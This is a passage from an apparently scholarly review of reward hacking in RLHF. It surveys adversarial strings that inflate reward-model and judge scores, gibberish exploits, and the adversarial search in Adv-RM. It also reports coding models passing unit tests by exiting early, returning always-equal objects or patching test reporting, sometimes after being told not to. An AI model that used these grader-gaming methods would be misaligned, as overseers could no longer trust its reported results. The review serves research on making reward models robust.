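For the one-word question, the search found "LIFE." preceded by two asterisks, which chat models use for bold text. This answer scored 9.4, while "LOVE" alone had scored 4.6. Under the standard preference formula, a 4.8-point gap means that people should choose the answer with the stray asterisks 99% of the time, which is hard to believe.

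When the researchers asked "What is the best thing ever?" and allowed about 20 tokens, the highest-scoring string, at 9.7, praised authentic love and ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one high-scoring string began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!" These strings are ungrammatical but recognizably about the question. They exaggerate things that people often reward, such as warmth, emphasis and a claim to expertise.

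When the search minimized the reward instead, it produced jumbled code with scores as low as −17, so this reward model does not reward nonsense in general. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that random tokens averaged −3.4 on a leading reward model, although reinforcement learning found other gibberish that averaged 43.8.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues offered these longer strings as a proof of concept and did not compare their quality with that of ordinary responses that had the same scores.

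### One string for many wrong solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared gradient search with reinforcement learning on the same process reward models. They studied two Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All three score each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. Skywork's models estimate the chance of eventual success, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

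They first edited solutions without any optimization. On the two 7-billion-parameter models, rewording a solution or changing its length lowered the reward by at most 0.04 on average. The models responded less consistently to real errors. An invented assumption lowered Qwen's reward by 0.78 and Skywork's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered Qwen's reward by 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered them by 0.32 and 0.20, respectively, although the paper describes Skywork as reliably catching this mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it.

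Next they searched for strings that would raise the rewards of flawed solutions. They ran a relaxed continuous search for 1,000 rounds, optimizing each string on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and then testing it on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. For Skywork, the string followed the solution. For Qwen, it came between the question and the solution, because a string placed after the first error would have had no influence.

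| Reward model | Tokens added | Reward on the 2024 solutions | Reward on the 2025 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
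| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

On the smaller Skywork model, adding 100 tokens quadrupled the reward of solutions that were still wrong, and the same string worked almost as well on problems it had not been tuned for. The successful strings were mainly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore". Adding a single token had little effect, so an exhaustive search over one-token additions would have made this model look much safer than it is.

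Tiwari and colleagues concluded that the larger Skywork model is partly robust and that Qwen's model resists the attack. They suggested that larger models may be harder to exploit this way and that taking the lowest step score prevents a string from inflating the reward.

### Was the attack too weak?

The search may not have found the best strings. On the larger Skywork model, the best 100-token string scored slightly lower than the best 50-token string, although 50 extra tokens should rarely hurt if the search can choose harmless ones. On Qwen's model, every optimized string lowered the reward of the 2024 solutions. Yet making a solution wordier had lowered its reward by only 0.01 on average, so strings that do almost no harm probably exist. If the search missed those, it could also have missed harmful ones.

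*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a way to test whether an attack fails because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Researchers first use brute force to find an input that succeeds, then run the attack over the same set of inputs. If the attack fails, it is flawed, because a successful input exists. The single-token rows in the table would suit this test. Scoring each of about 150,000 vocabulary tokens on all eight solutions would take about 1.2 million evaluations and would show whether the gradient search found the best token.

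### When reinforcement learning finds more

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With Qwen's reward model, the policy reached a perfect score of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to 0%. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematics, so it has no mathematical errors to reduce its minimum step score.

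Gradient search had failed on this reward model, but it could only add a string in front of a fixed solution, whose worst step still determined the reward. GRPO could change the whole response, including where it stopped, so it could leave out every step that might be wrong. Using the lowest step score therefore does not prevent exploitation in general, though it may still make it hard to raise the reward of a solution that contains an error.

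Chat models commonly begin responses with sentences like this useless one, but they rarely stop there. A policy could therefore discover this exploit by sampling.

A direct comparison would let the gradient search rewrite the whole response. GCG doesn't change the number of tokens, so researchers would have to start it from a string about as long as the known exploit. If the search then reached 1.0, holding the solution fixed would explain the earlier failure; if it didn't, the search method would be the cause.

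The same training against the smaller Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy improved little, peaking at 3% to 4%. This policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. It solved almost no AIME problems to begin with, so the experiment could hardly have shown a decline in true quality.

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The researchers attributed this drop, which is 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the reward model may also overrate wrong mathematical content.

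On this reward model, gradient search did better than GRPO. Adding the string it found brought the 2025 solutions to 0.924, while the GRPO-trained policy reached 0.641, though the two methods started from different solutions. The researchers did not train a policy against the larger Skywork model, so the only evidence that it may be robust comes from the gradient search.

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how training can reach an extreme exploit through small improvements. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, using a learned reward model's score as the true quality. The proxy reward was that score plus a potentially enormous bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word and earned proxy rewards above a billion. PPO adjusted its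 penalty throughout to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.5, but this did not prevent the collapse. The researchers deliberately built this flaw into the reward, so the experiment does not show that real reward models have one like it.

### Are exploits narrow peaks?

One possible reason training might miss bad but high-scoring responses is that they occupy narrow peaks, where changing a few tokens lowers the score sharply. A policy that varies its responses would then rarely earn the reward, and a small update could easily overshoot the peak. If the high-reward region is broad instead, many variants of a response earn the reward, and training can reinforce them together.

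Tiwari and colleagues perturbed each string, measured the rewards, and calculated the volume under the reward surface. For 100 tokens on the smaller Skywork model, the volume was 1.495 around the optimized string and 0.689 around a random one. They concluded that the exploits lie in wide, stable peaks.

A taller peak has a larger volume by this measure even if it is no wider. The single-token result for Qwen's model helps to separate height from width. Its reward was 0.355, exactly a quarter of its volume of 1.420, which would fit a nearly flat surface over a region with an area of 4. If all the measurements used a region of that size, the average reward around Skywork's 100-token string was about 0.37. That is considerably lower than the string's own reward of 0.95, but well above the average of 0.17 around a random string.

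The 100-token string on Qwen's model had the largest volume in the study, 1.570, but its reward was only 0.437, lower than the reward for the solutions without a string. An optimizer therefore can't necessarily exploit a broad region.

A region can also be broad in this sense and still be almost impossible to find by sampling. Suppose that every position in a 100-token string could take any of 1,000 tokens without lowering the reward. There would then be 10³⁰⁰ successful strings, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁸ strings in total, so a random string would succeed with a probability of 10⁻²¹⁸. A policy's chance of finding the region depends on the total probability it gives to the strings in it, which the region's volume does not measure.

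The results on new problems are better evidence that the exploit is robust. Skywork's string worked on solutions to problems it was not optimized for, so a policy that learned to add it could earn the reward repeatedly. However, this evidence comes from only eight test solutions.

### Attacks on model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, which read a response and give a verdict in words. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies JudgeDeceiver as the first attack to optimize text against such judges. Three detection methods, two of them based on perplexity, missed between 40% and 100% of its attacks. The survey also reports one comparison in which GCG strings failed to transfer beyond the model they were optimized for. If that holds for reward models, a second model with different training could catch many of these strings.

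Li, Wu and Liu (2025) argue in *AdvJudge-Zero* that gradient-based strings are a poor guide to what happens in training. They put the perplexity of such strings at between 1 million and 100 million, so a typical token in them has a probability of one in a million or less. Their method uses a beam search without gradients over tokens to which the judge assigns high probability, and finds strings of one to seven tokens with a perplexity between 1 and 100.

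They tested these strings on six general-purpose judges, which decided whether an answer to a mathematics or reasoning question matched a reference answer. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string turned the verdict from "No" to "Yes" on more than 90% of the wrong answers. These rates are high partly because the researchers tried many strings on each question, and the median success rate of a single string was 30%. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, however, the word "Okay" followed by a comma got a "Yes" in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset.

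In these tests the string replaced the whole response. When the researchers added it to a wrong solution instead, it succeeded at most 23% of the time on the Qwen and Gemma judges. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar contrast on Qwen's process reward model, where adding a string to a flawed solution failed but removing the solution worked.

Li and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against the 30-billion-parameter judge, without showing the policy any of the strings. In 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems, and 3 of 10 on easier school problems, the policy learned to get many wrong answers approved. Across both sets, 88% of the wrongly approved answers were empty. A 7-billion-parameter policy exploited the judge less, but each of its three runs still produced between 96 and 191 wrongly approved answers.

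The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings they had found. None of the 20 new runs collapsed, and the number of wrongly approved empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74.

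## What does the same reinforcement learning find from another starting point or with another target?

Policy-gradient training can find far worse responses than ordinary RLHF usually produces. One experiment showed this by changing the text that training starts from, and another by changing the reward it optimizes. Both used a standard algorithm that learned only from the current policy's own samples, so a different search method cannot explain the results.

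### Starting from gibberish

In an attack called TOMPA, Zhang and colleagues applied a fixed substitution to the policy's output before it reached the reward model. In one version, they shuffled the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once, before training. If the shuffle maps "dog" to "Concat", the reward model receives "Concat" wherever the policy wrote "dog". A fluent story about a girl and her dog becomes a jumble of code fragments, punctuation and words from many languages. The reward model scores the jumble, and GRPO uses that score to adjust the probabilities of the tokens the policy originally wrote.

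Write π₀ for the initial policy and Φ for the shuffle. Ignoring cases where different tokens spell the same text, the reward model receives a text s with probability

π₀(Φ⁻¹(s))

where Φ⁻¹ undoes the shuffle. The probabilities are the same as before but belong to different strings. One kind of gibberish becomes as common as fluent English was, and fluent English becomes as rare as gibberish was.

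In a second version, the policy and the reward model came from different model families, which number their tokens differently. The researchers looked up the policy's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, and this mismatch also turns fluent text into gibberish.

They trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each step used 64 prompts, with eight responses of at most 2,048 tokens per prompt, and there was no KL penalty. They then tested the policies on 100 other prompts and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers. The two reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

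| Reward model | Responses | Average reward | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| | Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| | Shuffled vocabulary, after training | 43.78 | 100% |
| | Other model's vocabulary, after training | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | GPT-5's answers | 8.12 | |
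| | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| | Shuffled vocabulary, after training | 14.81 | 92.9% |
| | Other model's vocabulary, after training | 16.86 | 97.9% |

The Llama reward model scores the gibberish learned in training 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the standard preference formula, that gap means a person would choose GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. These responses are adversarial in the strong sense, since any reader can see that they are garbage.

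The shuffled text initially scored well below random tokens, so the policy did not start near an exploit. Its score rose about 62 points as training reinforced its own better-scoring samples. There must therefore be a path of gradually rising scores through gibberish, at least from this starting point. The exploit also seems general, since it worked on prompts outside the training set, and the best and worst of eight responses to the same prompt differed by less than two points on average.

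The version with two vocabularies is weaker evidence about text that a policy might write. Qwen3-8B, the policy used to attack the Llama reward model, has a larger vocabulary than Llama, so the researchers replaced every token ID too large for Llama's vocabulary with Llama's last token. That token is reserved and has no ordinary use, and the published example repeats it many times. An ordinary policy would almost never write it, and developers could easily filter it out. The shuffled version left special tokens unchanged, and its published example against the Llama model consists of pieces such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and fragments of various languages.

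Zhang and colleagues cut finished responses from the same version short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what remained. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and no length up to 1,792 tokens reached GPT-5's average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average score jumped from about 7 to above 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extreme reward appears only when the sequence is long enough. But cutting from the end also removes whatever the policy wrote last, so the final 256 tokens may contain the exploit. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, scoring only the first thousand tokens would not have revealed the extreme reward, and the token searches described earlier could not have found a response this long because they used strings of at most 133 tokens.

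### What would the missing control settle?

Zhang and colleagues' tables include no run of the same training without the substitution, so they don't show whether the starting point made the difference. If such a run produced readable answers that scored well below 43.78, ordinary starting text would have kept training away from the gibberish. If it also ended in gibberish, the substitution would have been unnecessary, and the lack of a KL penalty would be a more likely cause. The run could also score above 43.78 with good answers. The substitution makes good answers almost impossible to sample, so the attack cannot show whether gibberish earns the highest score an optimizer could reach on these reward models.

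The closest published run is by Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They also used GRPO with 64 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and prompts from WildChat. In one run, the reward model was a Skywork V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had fine-tuned on about 6,000 example responses and trained it for 120 steps.

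This policy's average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 7.1 to 33.1, although its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 59.7 to 55.6. Other language models judged the chat benchmarks, and a policy that answered in gibberish could hardly have scored so well. The comparison is imperfect because Bhaskar and colleagues used a different initial policy, allowed longer responses and applied a small KL penalty.

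A rough calculation suggests that the policy may have stayed readable because it never sampled the gibberish, even though its objective, penalty included, could have favoured it. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, so if it applied to raw scores, one point of reward would offset 1,000 nats. The objective could then favour gibberish with a 26.3-point lead even if it were up to 26,300 nats less probable than ordinary answers. 2,048 tokens chosen uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would have a log-probability of about −24,100 nats, which is within that limit. GRPO divides scores by their spread within a group, which makes the penalty stronger when that spread is more than a point. But repetitive gibberish is penalised less than random tokens, because a language model soon predicts the repetitions.

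Ordinary training does exploit errors that the initial policy already triggers. Bhaskar and colleagues took an older Skywork reward model and added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to its score for any response containing the word "absolutely". At the start, 3% of responses contained the word, or about 15 per batch. The share rose to 19% after 70 steps and 95% after 100. A model that reasoned before answering began at 1% and reached 96% by step 70, so initial frequency does not fully determine how fast training finds an error.

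Without the planted bonus, training against the older reward model exaggerated common habits. The model that did not reason before answering wrote 166 more words and nearly seven more bullet points per response than the initial policy. It also ended with an offer of further help 18 percentage points more often and praised its own answer 11 percentage points more often. These responses may be worse than they should be, but they are very different from the gibberish.

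### Rare errors under perfect gradients

The simplest explanation for the difference is that a policy cannot learn from gibberish it never samples. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that rare errors have little effect even in training with exact gradients, where every possible response contributes to every update.

Suppose that the proxy and gold rewards agree except on a set of responses Z, where they differ by at most Δ. Train one policy on each reward from the same start for a time T. The probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses then differ by at most ε throughout training, provided that the initial probability of Z is no more than

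2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Here B is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a response in their model. The proof shows that Z's probability can grow only slowly while it is small, because rare responses barely affect the gradient.

The guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. With Δ and B equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, an initial probability of about one in a million is low enough for T = 1. For T = 3, the guarantee requires a probability below about one in 500 trillion. A response that is harmless in a short run could therefore matter in a longer one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors may also have little effect on training.

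In these terms, Zhang and colleagues' shuffle raises the initial probability of gibberish from almost nothing to nearly one, so the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem covers only one prompt, rewards between −1 and 1, and a simple policy whose logits are linear in its parameters. Experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models provide some evidence that the idea applies beyond these conditions. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual test of reward models, the share of response pairs they rank correctly, to account for how much harm each misranking is expected to do. The adjusted tests usually predicted a policy's quality after RLHF better than the standard one, though sometimes still weakly.

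They also proved that common responses with mediocre rewards can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Fluent answers with decent scores might stall an ordinary run in this way, even if gibberish scores higher.

A poor starting point can also undo the benefit of a better reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, and trained a new reward model in each round on comparisons that included the latest policy's responses. When they restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time, it improved with every round. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it did not recover from early overoptimization, which they attribute to falling entropy, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. The two versions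 also had different reward models, because each version's comparisons included its own policy's responses.

### Seeking responses that two reward models disagree on

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, kept an ordinary starting point and changed the target. Their method, Adv-RM, trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The training uses two reward models, both scaled so that scores average zero and have a standard deviation of one. The policy tries to write responses that the first model rates above average and the second rates very low. Its reward is

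R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T(x)

R₁ − C, otherwise

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores and T(x) is the first model's average score for the initial policy's responses to prompt x. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. C is a penalty for falling below the threshold. (The appendix gives its value as −25, but subtracting a negative number would reward failure, so the intended value must be 25.)

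For example, with λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a response with scores of 1 and −3 gets a reward of 31. If the second score were 0.5 instead, the reward would be −4. A response with a first score of −0.5 gets −25.5, whatever its second score. Once a response is above the threshold, lowering the second score by one point adds as much reward as raising the first by ten. So training mainly pushes the policy toward text that the second model scores low, while keeping the first score above average.

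Both parts of the formula matter. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack never succeeded by their strict measure, presumably because the policy could write text that both models reject. When they gave the two scores equal weight, the attack succeeded only 16% of the time.

They first tested the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and two 8-billion-parameter proxies, which they trained on the same comparisons in different orders. An attack succeeded if the proxy preferred one response to another and the gold model had the opposite preference. The strict measure required the response's proxy score to be above the initial policy's average and its gold score to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

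For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on the proxy reward alone for 150 steps, three times as long as it took to reach its best gold reward. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99% of the time, or 93% by the strict measure. The over-trained policy succeeded 8% of the time, or 3% by the strict measure, and often wrote good responses with small flaws, such as too much formatting. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the researchers kept whichever of four Adv-RM responses to each prompt had the most disagreement. Without filtering, Adv-RM's strict success rate was still 73%.

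Both policies started from the same model, so either could reach these bad responses by sampling. But the two targets rewarded different intermediate steps. Suppose that leaving out a comma barely affects the first score but lowers the second. Adv-RM reinforces the omission and can go on to remove all the punctuation. Ordinary training doesn't reward the first omission, so it doesn't push the policy to leave out more. How easily training reaches an error can therefore depend heavily on the target.

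Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large public reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response.

| Reward model | Responses it overrated | Adv-RM success | Over-trained policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long texts with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% |
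| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Language-model judges did not always agree with the human judges. Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the attacks on the Skywork model but only 24% of those on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. An experiment on Nemotron that used this judge to measure true quality would have missed most of the failures that people recognized. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so most of the errors were specific to one model.

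These success rates do not show that the errors are extreme. To count as a success, a response's score from the first model need only be above average, and good responses may score higher. If so, maximizing that score would produce good responses instead. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish scores far above GPT-5's answers, so a strong enough optimizer would produce the gibberish.

### Does ordinary training eventually reach these errors?

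Bukharin and colleagues used their attacks to repair reward models. They paired each adversarial response with an above-average response from the initial policy and marked the adversarial one as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

They then ran ordinary RLHF against the repaired reward model. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the synthetic setting, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the reward declined later. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

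This could mean that ordinary training would have reached these errors in a longer run, and that removing them delayed the collapse. But the examples could also have taught the reward model something more general, such as giving lower scores to strange text. That would help with errors that ordinary training does reach, even if it never reaches the ones in the examples.

Several results make the second explanation plausible. Bukharin and colleagues found that an earlier method, which adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts, also worked well, even though ordinary training is unlikely to move toward such answers. Training was less stable than with Adv-RM. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on responses with spelling errors, gradient-guided token swaps, inserted sentences and small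 changes to the token embeddings. None of these examples came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model. Policies trained against the hardened models still stayed closer per token to the initial policy, and a language-model judge preferred their responses. In one comparison, the hardened model's policy won 46% of the time and lost 43%.

Better predictions on ordinary responses do not seem to fully explain this small gain. The most strongly hardened model predicted held-out comparisons less well than the unhardened one, yet its policy still won more often than it lost.

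Ordinary samples can also correct errors in a reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, gold reward in the first round fell below zero past a KL divergence of about 200 nats. After they retrained the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own responses and restarted the policy, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The comparisons corrected errors on or near the path the policy takes in ordinary training.

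Adv-RM's benefit to ordinary training is therefore weak evidence about where the errors it finds lie. The over-trained policy's excessive formatting also looks different from the missing punctuation and repeated prompts in the adversarial responses. One could test the connection directly by saving copies of an ordinary policy throughout training and measuring how much probability each copy gives to the adversarial responses. If that probability rises steadily, training is moving toward them. Another test could compare a reward model repaired with 1,000 adversarial responses to one repaired with 1,000 responses from an over-trained policy. If both delayed the collapse equally, the adversarial search would have added little for ordinary training.

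### What a failed attack leaves open

After two rounds of repair, Adv-RM found no more successful attacks, but the repairs were based on the same kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test the repaired models against other standard attacks. In Tamber and colleagues' own experiments, training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on gradient-guided token swaps reduced the success of such swaps from 95% to 68%. But swaps that a language model proposed as plausible replacements still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, though they needed more edits on average (76 instead of 49).

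These attacks could use up to 512 rounds of edits. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets made reward models look more robust than they were. Adv-RM could have a similar problem, since a longer run or a different initial policy might still succeed after its second round.

Adding more examples of the same kind does not solve this. Bukharin and colleagues found in a synthetic experiment that about 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policy and that more pairs made it worse. They suggest that the pairs were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them.

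Adv-RM also depends on the second reward model to detect a bad response. Among ordinary responses, disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with gold reward (−0.05). Among the responses that Adv-RM produced, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore informative mainly when it is large.

The attack misses responses that both models overrate. With λ = 10, a terrible response that scores 2 with both models gets a reward of −18, so training makes it less likely. Two models trained on the same comparisons probably share many such errors.

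Zhang and colleagues' attack needs only one reward model, so it can find errors that reward models share. They attacked the Llama and Qwen reward models separately and did not report how either model scored the gibberish found by attacking the other. If the model that was not attacked gives that gibberish a low score, comparing the two models' scores would catch it. If both models give it a high score, they share the error, and neither Adv-RM nor a penalty on disagreement would remove it.

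## What changes when the policy can plan and knows how it is graded?

A model that reasons about its grader can find exploits that blind sampling would practically never produce. It can work out how the grader operates and write readable text or code that defeats it, perhaps in a single sample. Coding agents now do this regularly. In some experiments, the model found an exploit during training only when the prompt had described it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns programmed graders such as unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer, so it is less informative about learned reward models.

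### How a plan changes the odds

Suppose a coding model could pass every test by adding 30 tokens of code that stop the test program before it checks anything. While the model's reasoning covers only the programming problem, each of those tokens might have a probability of about 1 in 10. The whole passage would then have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so no training run would sample it.

Suppose the model writes out its reasoning first, and in one attempt in 1,000 it notes that the grader only checks whether the test program ends without an error. After that remark, the exploit code is easy to predict. If each of its 30 tokens now has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The exploit's total probability is then 1/1,000 × 4%, or about 1 in 24,000. A hint in the prompt can raise this by making the remark more common. If the model makes the remark in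 half of all attempts, the exploit appears in about one attempt in 47.

| How often the model considers the grader | Exploit's initial probability | Expected examples in a batch of 512 | KL divergence if the policy learns to use it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10⁻³⁰ | Practically none | 69 nats |
| Once in 1,000 attempts | 1 in 24,000 | 0.02 | 10 nats |
| Half the time, after a hint | 1 in 47 | 11 | 3.9 nats |

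The exploit is equally bad in every row, but it becomes much easier to find, and the policy has to move less far to adopt it. (In the last row, the initial and trained policies both see the hint.)

Reasoning can also make an exploit more general. When a model's reasoning includes a remark about the grader, training reinforces that remark along with the code, and the remark applies to every problem with the same kind of test. Ordinary sampling might have to find a separate trick for each problem. The ability to reason about the grader could also let a model deliberately avoid certain responses, which training then cannot reinforce.

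### Larger agents in simulated worlds

Researchers had seen abrupt failures in more capable agents before language models could reason this way. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations (road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and an Atari game). They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agents' behaviour also changed abruptly.

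In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop them on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped cars never reached their destination.

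More capability was not always harmful. In the Atari game, one flawed reward gave the agent credit for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they also scored more points in the actual game.

These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered, but the settings are very different. Gao and colleagues compared two pretrained language models, one five times the size of the other. Each wrote a single response per prompt and had no information about its reward model. Pan and colleagues compared agents over a much wider range of sizes, and those agents took long sequences of actions whose effects they could observe. Any network could make a car brake, but only a larger one learned that stopping on the ramp would raise the average speed of all the traffic.

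The two kinds of curve also have different horizontal axes. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes between separately trained agents of different sizes, while the smooth 2022 curves follow one policy as it moves away from its starting point. A developer could see a smooth curve for each model and still find that the next, larger model behaves quite differently.

### How quickly does a rare exploit take over?

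Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with exploits whose rarity was known. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Initial frequency | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
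| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The data don't support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to find. With a batch size of 128, even "Tuesday" would initially appear about once in five batches. Training would still not find a response with a probability of one in a trillion. The frequencies of the rarest words are also uncertain. All six percentages are whole multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story in 640.

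We would expect a change at an initial frequency of about 0.8%, where a batch of 128 contains one example on average, because at lower frequencies many batches contain nothing to reinforce. The table shows a change at about that point. Above 1%, each doubling of the initial frequency saved roughly three to five steps, while halving it from 0.31% to 0.16% added at least 55.

In another experiment, the rewarded word was "silver". Its frequency stayed near zero for a while and then rose to about half within roughly 20 steps. Steady reinforcement would produce the same shape. Suppose each step adds 0.3 to the logarithm of the odds that a response contains an exploit. If the exploit starts at one in a million responses, its frequency takes 31 steps to reach 1% and 15 more to reach 50%. An abrupt rise in frequency therefore doesn't show that the model has just discovered the exploit.

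The stated task also matters, because learning it competes with learning the exploit. "Silver" took over after 38 steps when the stated task was almost impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could improve at it gradually.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied test exploits in 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most of their settings, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution but did not show the function. The model could therefore write its own version that accepted wrong answers. The researchers recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the tests.

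A higher initial rate of exploitation did not always make the exploit take over sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of samples per problem also mattered. Drawing more samples per problem could make the takeover happen earlier, as we would expect if finding the exploit is part of the delay. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it happen earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers are rare on the hard problems that come later, so the exploit has less competition from them. Chance mattered too. When they used five runs to predict the typical takeover time of five more runs with identical settings, the average error was 24%.

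Limited exploration still reduces reward hacking in some models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues' Qwen 3 models did learn to exploit a loophole, possibly because it was the same for a whole set of problems, so a model that found it once could use it on all of them.

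### Exploits suggested by prompts and documents

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models learned to exploit coding tests during reinforcement learning. The models knew about the exploits either from a description in the prompt or from synthetic documents that the researchers added to the models' training text. A solution could beat the tests by ending the test program early with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a configuration file that causes failed tests to be reported as passed.

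Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings of the KL penalty. When the models were told about the exploits only through about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to use them, but neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to use the exploits.

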